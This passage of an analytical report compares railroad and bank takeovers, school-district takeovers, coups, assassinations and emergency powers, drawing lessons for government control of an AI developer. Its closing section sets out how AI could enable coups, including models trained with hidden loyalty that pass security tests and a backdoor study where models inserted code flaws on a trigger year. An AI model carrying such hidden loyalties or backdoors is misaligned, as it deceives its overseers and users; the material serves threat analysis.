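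That plan lasted two days. Thousands of companies could not be sure of paying their staff, and depositors at other regional banks were starting to withdraw money. The FDIC found no acceptable buyer over the weekend. On Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would fully protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed the same day. On Monday the FDIC moved all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and nearly all its assets into a bridge bank. The bridge bank's chief executive, Tim Mayopoulos, had previously run Fannie Mae under conservatorship.

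Officials improvised within the law. The requirement to choose the cheapest option has an exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system. To use it, the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each approve by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury secretary must then decide in consultation with the president. Officials could therefore change the plan in a weekend without claiming new powers, which Truman could not do.

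First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to buy the bridge bank on March 26, and the branches opened under its ownership the next day. First Citizens took all the deposits and about $72 billion of loans at a $16.5 billion discount, while the FDIC kept roughly $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell. The FDIC initially estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion. It charged other banks, mostly large ones, for protecting the uninsured deposits.

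Critics of the rescue argue that it made large depositors less careful, because they now expect the government to protect them whatever their bank does. Defenders reply that without it there would have been a series of runs at banks that had done nothing wrong, though nobody can know how far the runs would have spread. But the rescue did not protect the shareholders and senior managers, who had the most influence over the bank, and the managers lost their jobs.

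### State takeovers of school districts

The best statistical evidence on takeovers of public bodies comes from American schools. Locally elected boards run most school districts, but a state can remove a board's power and appoint someone else. *Do state takeovers of school districts work?* (Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg, 2023) counts 139 such takeovers in the three decades to 2023. State leaders cited financial trouble in 68% of them and poor academic performance in 46%, and often gave more than one reason.

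Schueler and Bleiberg (2022), in *Evaluating Education Governance*, examined 35 school district takeovers between 2011 and 2016. They used state test results that researchers had converted to a common scale so that states with different exams could be compared. They compared the change in each district's results after a takeover with the change over the same period in districts that kept local control. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT block used the same method.

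A study of state takeovers of school districts found no evidence that they improved achievement on average, according to Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows*. English results dipped in the early years but showed no effect by the fourth year, and there was no clear effect in mathematics. Results improved in Camden, New Jersey, and Lawrence, Massachusetts, but got worse in East St. Louis, Illinois, and Chester Upland, Pennsylvania. Takeovers did the most harm in districts that had been performing relatively well, and on average they were more harmful in districts where most students were Black.

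The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the takeovers, which they may not have, because states do not choose districts at random. Takeovers would look better than they were if states tend to step in after an unusually bad year, since results would have recovered somewhat anyway, and worse if states step in during a steady decline. Later work supports the general conclusion but has the same problem. Chalkbeat reported in 2026 that Schueler's study of 45 takeovers between 2010 and 2018 found no long-run improvement in achievement. Scores in Houston have risen since Texas took over its schools in 2023, but one district's results do not show that takeovers raise scores on average.

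States have been better at repairing finances. Schueler and her colleagues (2025) found that 104 takeovers raised annual spending by about $2,000 per pupil after five years and improved some measures of solvency. Much of the money went to debt and employee benefits, which may help explain why pupils did not learn more. Districts with mostly Black students rarely received more than a small share of the increase, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024).

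A takeover can also leave schools much as they were. Chalkbeat notes that spending per student, class sizes and the number of charter schools generally changed little in the 35 districts. Removing a board changes who makes decisions, but it does not by itself change what happens in the classroom.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The takeovers that went well tended to keep experienced staff, give them one narrow task, have money and legal authority ready, and have a clear way to end. But these are a few well-known American cases, so they can suggest what matters but not prove it, and each of these conditions has at least one exception.

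Keeping staff is most useful when outsiders could not do the work. In the middle of a war, McAdoo could not have replaced the people who knew how to run a railroad. The FDIC reportedly offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees one and a half times their normal pay to stay for 45 days. By contrast, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, New Orleans schools dismissed more than 7,000 employees, and the state turned most of the schools into charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Chalkbeat reports that high school graduation rates later rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. But the city could recruit new teachers from across the country, spending also rose sharply, and the reforms took years. An emergency controller rarely has that much time or that many potential replacements.

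A narrow task makes it easier to see whether a takeover is working and when it is finished. Moving deposits to a solvent bank is a much more precise task than improving a city's schools, and even in education, states have done better at fixing finances than at improving student learning. Lawrence, Massachusetts, is the exception, because its takeover raised achievement across the district and largely sustained the gains for seven years. Massachusetts then tried similar reforms in three other cities and succeeded only in Springfield. In both Lawrence and Springfield, local representatives had formal power over some decisions. That may have helped the state design reforms that suited each school, though the study design cannot separate the effect of local power from other differences between the cities.

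Legal authority seems harder to do without than money. Truman had capable managers and working mills, but he lost the mills because no law supported the seizure. The railroad takeover began nearly three months before Congress provided its $500 million fund, and it still worked, because the railroads had their own income and nobody seriously doubted Wilson's power to take them, though McAdoo said that all his plans were tentative until the money arrived. A bank without cash could not have waited nearly that long.

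A defined exit needs pressure to end control as well as a rule saying when it should end. The FDIC knows what a finished bank resolution looks like, and the bank loses value with every day of delay. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the agency in control also decides when the companies are ready to leave, the Treasury benefits from their profits, and a badly managed exit could raise mortgage costs for millions of voters, so nobody in government loses much by waiting. The railroads went back to their owners even though the legal deadline had not started to run. The owners wanted them back, the agency was losing money, and the public was tired of wartime restrictions. A deadline matters most when such pressures are absent, as they are at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

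### Where an AI developer differs

The FDIC can move millions of bank accounts over a weekend because a deposit is a promise to pay a fixed sum, which is worth the same to the customer at any sound bank. It can also look for buyers among thousands of banks. An AI customer needs the model's actual work, and another developer's model may do it differently or worse. Only a handful of companies could run a leading AI developer, and most of them are its direct competitors, so a quick sale could give one of them much more power. Large banks have to write plans for their own failure in advance, and an AI developer could do the same, but it could not count on finding many willing buyers.

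An AI developer's know-how is also harder to keep than a railroad's. In 1918 the government controlled all the main lines, so an executive who disliked federal control could not join a competing railroad. AI researchers usually can leave for a rival, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its deposits moved as planned after it failed, but some of the people who understood its customers left. Two months after the failure, First Citizens sued the British bank HSBC, accusing it of poaching more than 40 former Silicon Valley Bank employees.

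Compensation would also be harder to calculate for an AI developer. The 1918 formula was based on average income, which suited established companies with steady earnings. A hypothetical AI developer that lost $5 billion in its first year and $2 billion in its second, then made $4 billion in its third, would have an average loss of $1 billion a year, although investors might value it at hundreds of billions. The Federal Control Act let the president negotiate a different sum when a company's recent earnings were so exceptional that using the average would be plainly unfair. That exception would probably apply to most frontier developers, and the dispute over value could last long after the emergency.

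The most important difference is that the AI system itself may be the danger. Wilson took over the railroads, Truman seized the steel mills, and the FDIC takes over failed banks in order to keep a service going. A government that seized an AI developer because its model was dangerous would have to decide which services were safe to continue before it knew exactly what was wrong. Older models might cover some of the need, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But if an essential service depended on the dangerous model, keeping it running would also prolong the danger. The experienced staff needed to make the takeover work might also be the people who had misjudged the risk.

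## What has followed coups, assassinations and foreign-imposed regime change?

The takeovers of railroads and banks left the government in place. Coups, assassinations and foreign-imposed regime changes remove a country's leader, and the people who lose power may fight to get it back. In an assassination, someone kills a leader without trying to take the leader's place. In a coup, soldiers or other people inside the state unseat the leader unconstitutionally. In a foreign-imposed regime change, another country's government removes the leader by force or threats, but the leader's country remains formally independent.

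Coups, assassinations and foreign-imposed regime change tend to happen in countries that are already in trouble, so selection effects can easily distort estimates of their effects. Researchers have dealt with this problem most convincingly for assassinations.

### When chance decides whether a leader dies

Comparing countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where nobody tried would be misleading. Jones and Olken (2007) found in *Hit or Miss?* that attempts on a leader's life are more than twice as likely in wartime and about 30% more likely in autocracies, so many of the countries where the leader was killed might have changed anyway.

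Jones and Olken therefore compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Once a gun has fired or a bomb has exploded, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of luck. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. He had to catch a train because bad weather had grounded his flight. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders. If only luck separates the two groups, the countries whose leaders died should otherwise resemble those whose leaders survived, and later differences between them are probably effects of the death.

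Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 from newspaper archives. Of these, 59 succeeded. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker actually used the weapon. They adjusted for the type of weapon because attackers choose it and success rates differ: guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and explosives only 7%. They also checked eight features of the countries and leaders in the year before each attempt, including war, democracy and the leader's age. Only population differed clearly between successful and failed attempts, and one difference in eight could easily be chance.

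| Situation before the attempt | What differed when the leader died | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | A move to democracy by the next year was 13 percentage points more likely | Strong |
| Democracy | No change in institutions | No effect found |
| Smaller armed conflict | The conflict was 33 points more likely to intensify | Moderate, from few cases |
| Major war | The war was 25 points less likely to continue | Weak, and absent in data since 1946 |
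| Peace | No difference in whether a war began | No effect found |

Ten years after an assassination attempt, a country whose autocrat had died was 19 percentage points more likely to be a democracy than one whose autocrat had survived, although the gap had shrunk considerably after 20 years. Lawful changes of leader also became more common. Jones and Olken suggest that autocrats matter more than democratic leaders because they have fewer constraints. In a democracy, courts, legislatures and elections limit what any one leader can change, and they remain after the leader's death.

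These results do not make assassination a good way to spread democracy. The 13-point figure is the gap between success and failure, and a surviving autocrat may tighten his grip. To separate the two effects, Jones and Olken compared both groups with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader. This comparison is less reliable because attempts do not happen at random. It suggests that killing an autocrat raises the chance of a move to democracy by about 13 points, while a failed attempt lowers it by about 1 point. Since roughly three-quarters of attempts fail, the average effect of trying is

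0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 = 2.5 percentage points.

When Jones and Olken measured lawful successions instead, the average effect of an attempt was close to zero. An attempt makes a country's future less predictable but, on average, not much better. The estimates rest on only 59 deaths in 130 years, so the results for war are very uncertain.

### Do coups lead to elections or to new dictators?

*Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) counts 232 successful coups in 94 countries since 1950, about a quarter of them against democratically elected governments. Researchers disagree about whether coups have become better for democracy since the Cold War.

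Marinov and Goemans (2014) offer the hopeful view in *Coups and Democracy*. They found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, whereas most later coups led to competitive elections. An earlier draft, *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), used data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001 and found that 74% of successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years.

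*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) attributes the elections that followed coups after the Cold War to dependence on Western aid. During the Cold War, a coup leader who lost Western money could turn to the Soviet Union. Once that alternative disappeared, the European Union and later the United States began withholding aid from new regimes that did not hold elections soon. The countries that relied most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups. In Niger, General Salou Djibo held elections after a 2010 coup, but only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

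Goemans and Marinov use a simple model to show how such pressure also affects who attempts a coup. Let s be the value of the current government's policies to a potential plotter, and m the value of the policies that an elected government would choose. Let a be the chance that the coup succeeds, and b the chance that the plotter could then keep power without elections. Keeping power is worth 1, and failing at either stage is worth 0. After a successful coup, the plotter prefers elections if m is larger than b. He attempts the coup in the first place if

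a × (the larger of b and m) > s.

Suppose that a and m are both 0.5 and b is 0.7 (these figures are invented). A plotter who is fairly content with the current government, with s at 0.3, attempts a coup because it is worth a × b = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to him, which is more than s. He then tries to keep power. If donors threaten to cut off aid and b falls to 0.3, he would do better to hold elections after a coup. The coup is then worth only a × m = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to him, which is less than s, so he doesn't attempt one. A plotter who dislikes the government more, with s at 0.1, still attempts a coup and then holds elections.

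Donors can therefore raise the share of coups that lead to elections partly by discouraging coups that would not. That is a benefit, and the number of coups did fall after 1992. But it also means the 74% figure does not show how a typical Cold War plotter would have behaved under the new rules.

The pressure works only while coup leaders have no other source of support. After Egypt's army overthrew an elected president in 2013, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered an immediate aid package of about $12 billion, according to Oxford University Press (2016). A study that ends in 2001 cannot measure how often coup leaders now find such support.

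*Are coups good for democracy?*, by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, is the main challenge to the hopeful view. It excludes coups against elected governments because they can hardly advance democracy, and because those countries often return to elections quickly, which makes coups look better than they are. Among coups against dictatorships, the share that led to democracy within two years rose from 14% during the Cold War to 40% between 1990 and 2015. But new dictatorships remained the most common result, following 56% of coups in the earlier period and 50% in the later one. Most of the rest replaced the leader without changing the regime.

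These shares do not show what the coups caused, since a dictatorship that suffers a coup may already be close to collapse. Derpanopoulos and colleagues therefore compared years with and without a recent coup within the same dictatorship, using data on 285 dictatorships. The chance of a new dictatorship was 19 percentage points higher after a coup during the Cold War, and 27 points higher after a coup since then. Coups since 1990 seemed to make democracy more likely, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Repression increased after coups that created new dictatorships and decreased after the coups since 1990 that led to democracy.

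The political scientist Michael Miller reanalysed the data, and the debate that followed was largely about which years to compare. Niger, for example, had coups in 1974, 1996, 1999 and 2010. The original method compares years only within each of Niger's dictatorships, so lasting differences between regimes do not affect the result. The alternative compares years across all of Niger's dictatorships, which uses more of the country's history but may confuse the effect of a coup with differences between regimes. In their reply to Miller, Derpanopoulos and colleagues show that the two methods give different results. Coups have also been rare since 1990, so both methods rely on few cases.

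Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) used another measure, sorting countries into broad categories from autocracy to full democracy and checking them again two years after each coup.

| Study | Coups included | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and Marinov | Successful coups, 1960–2001 | A competitive election within five years | 74% of coups after 1990 |
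| Derpanopoulos and colleagues | Successful coups against dictatorships, 1950–2015 | The kind of regime that followed | From 1990, 50% new dictatorships and 40% democracies |
| Predictive Heuristics | 227 successful coups | Change of category after two years | No change in 41%, the most common result |

These results can all be true. A general who rules for four years and then allows a competitive election counts as a success in the first study, but may count as the founder of a new dictatorship in the second. Counting elections makes sense for studying whether foreign donors can influence coup leaders. The kind of regime matters more to people living under the new government, and the record on that is much less encouraging.

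The public's actions also seem to affect what follows a coup. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) measured any movement towards democracy or autocracy after a coup, including changes too small to change the type of regime. They found that coups are more likely to lead towards democracy when large numbers of people mobilize. Without that pressure, rulers tend to respond to a divided elite with more repression.

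### What coups do to growth

Some supporters of coups argue that a military government can push through painful economic reforms that elected politicians avoid. Meyersson tested this by comparing successful coups with failed ones, much as Jones and Olken did with assassinations.

In countries that had been more democratic, a successful coup lowered growth in income per person by as much as 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade. A country that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would end the decade about 9% to 12% poorer as a result. These coups tended to reverse economic reforms, especially in finance, and to increase debt and the risk of a severe economic crisis. Social spending fell too. In more autocratic countries, the estimates were smaller and sometimes positive, but very imprecise. Meyersson suggests that a coup in an autocracy is often just the usual way of changing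 leaders, while a coup in a democracy also changes the institutions.

Luck plays a smaller part in whether a coup succeeds than in whether a bullet hits its target. Plotters in Spain failed in 1981 partly because they forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to call loyal officers. In Chile in 1973, plotters reportedly cut the telephone lines of a loyal admiral and sabotaged his car. Plotters who are better organised or have more public support are more likely to succeed, and either difference could also affect the economy afterwards. Meyersson got similar results with two other methods, including one that matches countries with similar characteristics. That makes the finding for democracies more credible, though less secure than one from a comparison based on chance.

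### When a foreign government removes the leader

The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten did the main research on foreign-imposed regime change. They collected 107 cases, from Austria's intervention in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies in 1821 to the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003, according to Peceny (2014) in *Article Review 26*. Their statistical analysis in *Forced to Be Free?* covers 70 cases from the twentieth century.

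On average, countries where outsiders removed a leader became little more democratic than similar countries where nobody intervened. Downes and Monten, in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, report that interventions by democracies did no better than those by autocracies, and that the United States did no better than other democracies.

Interveners did worst when they removed a leader and left the rest of the political system alone. A leader installed from abroad often lacks broad support at home and depends on the foreign government, so he has good reason to avoid a free election. After US-backed coups, the Shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both established dictatorships. Carlos Castillo Armas, who took power in Guatemala in 1954, was shot dead three years later and is on Jones and Olken's list of assassinated leaders.

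This differs from the finding that an autocrat's death makes democracy more likely, possibly because an assassin kills the leader without choosing a successor, while a foreign government usually picks someone who will serve its interests. The studies also make different comparisons. Jones and Olken compared autocrats who were killed with autocrats who survived an attack, whereas Downes and Monten compared countries where a foreign power intervened with countries where none did.

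Interveners who also build new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, seem to have more success in bringing about democracy. This relationship is strong in the full data, but interveners may put more effort into countries where democracy already has a good chance. When Downes and Monten compared only countries with similar domestic conditions, the relationship became too weak to be conclusive. They found that new institutions help mainly in countries that are already fairly rich, have few ethnic and social divisions and have been democracies before. Governments often target poor and weak states because they are easier to overthrow, yet these states are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

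Peceny's main criticism is that the study's strict definition excludes many relevant cases. It leaves out the peace settlement in Bosnia, several countries that became democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions, and El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an allied government to reform without removing its leader. Including these cases might make intervention look more successful, but the study also omits failures such as the US-backed rebels in Angola, who never took power. Peceny thinks the additions would probably offset each other, though nobody can be sure without doing the analysis.

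Interveners often care less about democracy than about getting a friendly and stable neighbour, but they tend not to get that either. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, examines two centuries of regime change and finds that it makes civil war and the violent removal of the new leader more likely, and that it does not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. The Cato Institute's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* also concludes from the academic literature that these missions rarely achieve their goals, though the institute has long been sceptical of military intervention.

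In a 2011 essay, excerpted by Bunk as *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes wrote that more than 40% of countries that experience foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. That figure doesn't measure how many of those wars the interventions caused. If 30% of these countries would have had a civil war anyway (an invented figure), regime change would account for only about 10 percentage points. Weak states attract interventions and are also prone to civil war, so the real share that would have had one anyway may be high.

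The essay also explains why regime change can lead to violence. Sometimes the violence is part of destroying the old regime. After a Romanian invasion removed Hungary's communist government in 1919, its successor killed about 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters. In other cases the new regime makes new enemies. In a passage quoted in Washington Monthly's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), Downes argues that regime change inevitably favours some groups and alienates others. Foreign governments usually know too little about local politics to predict the backlash, and they often lack the will to stay once people start to resist.

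### Iraq, Germany and Japan

US leaders justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by claiming that a democratic Iraq would encourage democracy across the region. But Iraq's Sunni and Shia communities were deeply divided, and the overthrow of Saddam Hussein set off a violent conflict between them. According to Downes and Monten, this made it much harder for Iraqis to agree on the compromises and power-sharing that a democracy needed.

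By 2013, about 4,500 American military personnel and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died in the Iraq War. Downes and Monten put the financial cost at over $4.5 trillion, including interest on war debts and long-term care for injured veterans. Iraq was barely more democratic than before the invasion, according to ratings by Freedom House, an American organization that measures political rights and civil liberties.

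Those ratings compare Iraq with its own past, not with what would have happened if Saddam had stayed in power. He might have ruled for decades, or Iraq might have had a civil war even without an invasion. A single case is also not enough to separate the effects of removing him from those of how the occupiers governed. The argument against the invasion is still strong, because the invasion's supporters would have to show that the alternative was bad enough to justify such heavy losses.

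Supporters of regime change often point to West Germany and Japan. The United States occupied both countries after the Second World War and introduced wide-ranging liberal reforms, and both became stable democracies and American allies. Their success shows that an outside power can help to build a democracy, but both already had industrial economies and relatively little ethnic or linguistic diversity. These are among the conditions that Downes and Monten associate with success, and Iraq met them much less fully.

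Germany and Japan had both favourable conditions and ambitious reforms by their occupiers, so they cannot show which mattered more. The wider data give some support to each explanation, but the evidence for reform efforts weakens when the comparison is limited to similar countries. Downes and Monten analysed 70 cases, which are a better basis for judging regime change than its two most famous successes.

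France, Belgium and the Netherlands are even weaker evidence that democracy can be imposed, because the Allied victory in 1945 removed German control and restored the democratic governments they had before the war. Those governments could build on existing laws, officials and public support, which a new government has to create.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Whoever takes over an AI developer can misjudge whose cooperation they need, as a foreign government can when it imposes regime change. Replacing managers favours some employees and alienates others, and outsiders may not realise which of the people they push aside are essential. Excluded employees are unlikely to resist violently, but they can resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

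Unclear authority is another shared problem. A leader installed by a foreign government has to satisfy both that government and the people he rules. Similarly, the head of an AI developer could be appointed by a ministry but depend on engineers, investors and cloud suppliers. If the ministry demanded a release that the engineers considered unsafe, staff might not know whose instructions to follow. That confusion would be particularly dangerous while they were trying to contain a faulty model.

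The studies also give some reason to doubt that replacing a chief executive is enough. If a model is dangerous because its training rewards cheating, a new chief executive who keeps the same training will have the same problem. But the comparison with countries is limited, because an AI company can change its training methods in weeks, while a country may need decades to develop the conditions that help democracy survive.

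The research methods may be more useful than the results. Researchers could use Jones and Olken's approach to study what government orders against AI systems achieve, comparing orders that took effect with orders that a court blocked. Where courts assign judges at random, which orders are blocked depends partly on chance. Far too few AI cases exist for this today, but governments could make it possible later by keeping good records now.

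The most important difference is that a model is not a population with political loyalties. Its weights do not change when a new controller arrives, and it does not belong to a community that has lost status or fears revenge. A model may still resist human control because of how it was trained, but that technical danger may exist whoever is in charge. The new controller can test the model, retrain it or restore an earlier version, none of which an occupying army can do with a population. The figures for civil war and democracy therefore cannot predict how a model will behave after a takeover. They are relevant only to the people around it, including users who are attached to it and might oppose its removal.

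## Do those who take emergency control give it back?

A new controller can restore an earlier version of a model without returning control to the people who used to run it. The best evidence on whether people give back temporary power comes from states of emergency, when a government gains extra powers, such as ruling by decree or suspending civil liberties, until a danger has passed. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) counted at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2014.

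### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), it would have a 3.5% chance in an emergency. Their 2019 paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the increase at 59% for the same period and number of countries, so its exact size seems to depend on how they ran the analysis.

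*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) summarizes its authors' own study, which used ratings from more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases of serious democratic erosion or breakdown. When a decline overlapped with a state of emergency, democracy eventually collapsed in 86% of cases. That figure would be more informative alongside the collapse rate for declines that did not overlap with an emergency.

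Turkey shows how an emergency can damage democracy. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Each step had a legal basis, which makes this kind of decline harder to resist than a military takeover.

But fragile democracies may also declare more emergencies, and this alone could produce the whole 75% gap. Suppose that fragile democracies have a 4% chance of declining each year and stable ones a 1% chance, and that emergencies make no difference to either. If fragile democracies account for a third of the ordinary years, the average risk in those years is

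1/3 × 4% + 2/3 × 1% = 2%.

If they account for five-sixths of the emergency years, the average risk in an emergency is

5/6 × 4% + 1/6 × 1% = 3.5%.

Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for economic development, inequality and other differences between countries, which should remove part of this distortion. But they could hardly adjust for a leader's private intention to dismantle democracy. In their earlier edition, they compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

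A crisis can also harm democracy without any emergency powers. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its damage by speeding up the growth of a repressive state and encouraging a populist style of politics. The 75% figure is therefore a good reason to watch a government closely during an emergency, but it doesn't measure what the emergency caused.

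### What constitutional rules change

Around 70% of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, according to *Contracting for Catastrophe*. The share has been about 90% since 2000, and the list of permitted grounds for declaring an emergency has grown. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score these provisions separately on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so.

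In their 2018 study, countries where it was easier to declare an emergency did so more often after natural disasters, but not over political turmoil. A government that feels threatened may declare an emergency whatever the rules are. Countries without constitutional emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than those with them, usually under ordinary statutes.

The pandemic allowed a closer comparison because almost every government faced the same threat at once. By May 10, 2020, 99 of them had declared an emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) studied 158 countries and found that governments were more likely to declare one where the constitution gave them more power. Their estimates also show that governments were more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was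 irrelevant.

Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely than others to act against journalists, despite suggestions that they used their new powers against the press. The constitution did seem to matter in autocracies, where 52% of those with generous constitutional emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with limited ones.

Two other results are worrying but hard to interpret. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that more people died in natural disasters where emergency rules gave the executive more advantages, even after adjusting for the disaster's severity. Those countries may have been worse prepared in other ways. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found, in a sample of 79 countries, that repression rose and further terrorist attacks became more likely after a declaration. But governments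 presumably declare emergencies when they already expect more attacks. Governments were less likely to declare one in an election year, which suggests that voters restrain them somewhat.

A leader who expects to gain enough from an emergency may have a reason to invite a crisis, according to *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which examines 147 constitutions. A leader who finds it too difficult to declare an emergency may act without declaring one. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government locked down the whole country by executive order. The Israel Democracy Institute describes the Indian government's wider use of presidential orders as undeclared rule by decree. In Bjørnskov and Voigt's pandemic data, 79% of democracies with weak decree powers declared an emergency,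 compared with between 41% and 60% of those with strong decree powers.

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits this pattern, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an export-control letter rather than an emergency declaration. Limits that apply only to declared emergencies would not have applied to it.

### How emergencies end

Laws differ in who has to act to keep an emergency going, and this seems to matter more than whether they contain a deadline.

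| Emergency | What the law required | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2022 | Parliament had to confirm it, and it lapsed after 30 days unless extended | 9 days |
| South Korea, 2024 | A majority of the National Assembly could end it | About 6 hours |
| Turkey, 2016 | Parliament had to approve each extension | 2 years |
| United States, over Iran, 1979 | The president had to renew it every year | More than 45 years |

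Canada's government declared an emergency on February 14, 2022, when protesters against pandemic rules were blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings. The declaration allowed it to ban gatherings and have banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau led a minority government, so he needed another party's votes for the House of Commons to confirm the declaration, which it did a week later. He revoked the declaration on February 23, after police had cleared the streets and while the Senate was still debating it.

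The law also required a public inquiry, which found in 2023 that the government had met the legal test, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had not. The ruling came two years after the emergency, too late to shorten it, although it may make the next government more careful. It was also fairly easy to tell that Canada's emergency had ended, because everyone could see that the trucks had gone.

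President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran, and used it to freeze Iranian state assets. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since Carter has renewed the emergency, which now supports sanctions for different reasons. The emergency ends each year unless the president renews it. This rule, called a sunset clause, has little effect because the president both holds the power and decides whether to renew it. Similarly, the federal agency that controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decides when its control should end.

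A 1976 law originally let the two chambers of Congress vote to end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. It ended only after the next election, when Joe Biden revoked it on his first day in office. Trump declared a new one when he returned in 2025.

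Letting a legislature vote on whether to extend an emergency is not enough of a check if the leader controls the legislature. In Turkey, Erdoğan's allies had a majority in parliament and extended the emergency seven times. When it expired in July 2018, parliament passed a law that kept many of the emergency powers.

Legislators also need to know what they are renewing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing one of the other two, which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress stopped the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. An official who controls a frontier AI model could hide even more from the legislators deciding whether the danger has passed.

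Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend clear time limits, the automatic expiry of any law passed during an emergency, and later review by courts, though they acknowledge that experience with court review is mixed. Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg are more optimistic, and argue in *The Bound Executive* (2021) that courts, legislatures and regional governments played an important part in restraining national leaders during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt answer that the dozens of lawsuits also show how often leaders tried to go too far.

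Requiring more approvals does not always keep governments within the law. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because some governments skipped a vote they might lose.

### Could AI remove the people who refuse?

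All these checks depend on people obeying them. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and he lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, it partly credited the Assembly's success to citizens who had stood in the way and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

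Someone planning a coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only the head of state, a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

The loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve him while appearing to serve its users. The model might pass every security test, and the army might then install it in military robots. A model that helped train its successors could pass the loyalty on. Simpler hidden behaviour is already possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not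 reliably remove this behaviour.

Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. This could give them an advantage that nobody else could match in planning strategy, designing weapons, persuading the public or breaking into computers. A mild form of exclusive access already exists, since Lutnick decided in June 2026 which organizations could use Mythos 5.

Any of this could produce a coup only if four conditions hold. AI has to become good enough to replace soldiers and officials, or at least to overpower them. Governments have to hand that work to AI without adequate checks. Whoever controls a model's training has to be able to determine whose orders it follows. And nobody else can have comparable systems to resist with.

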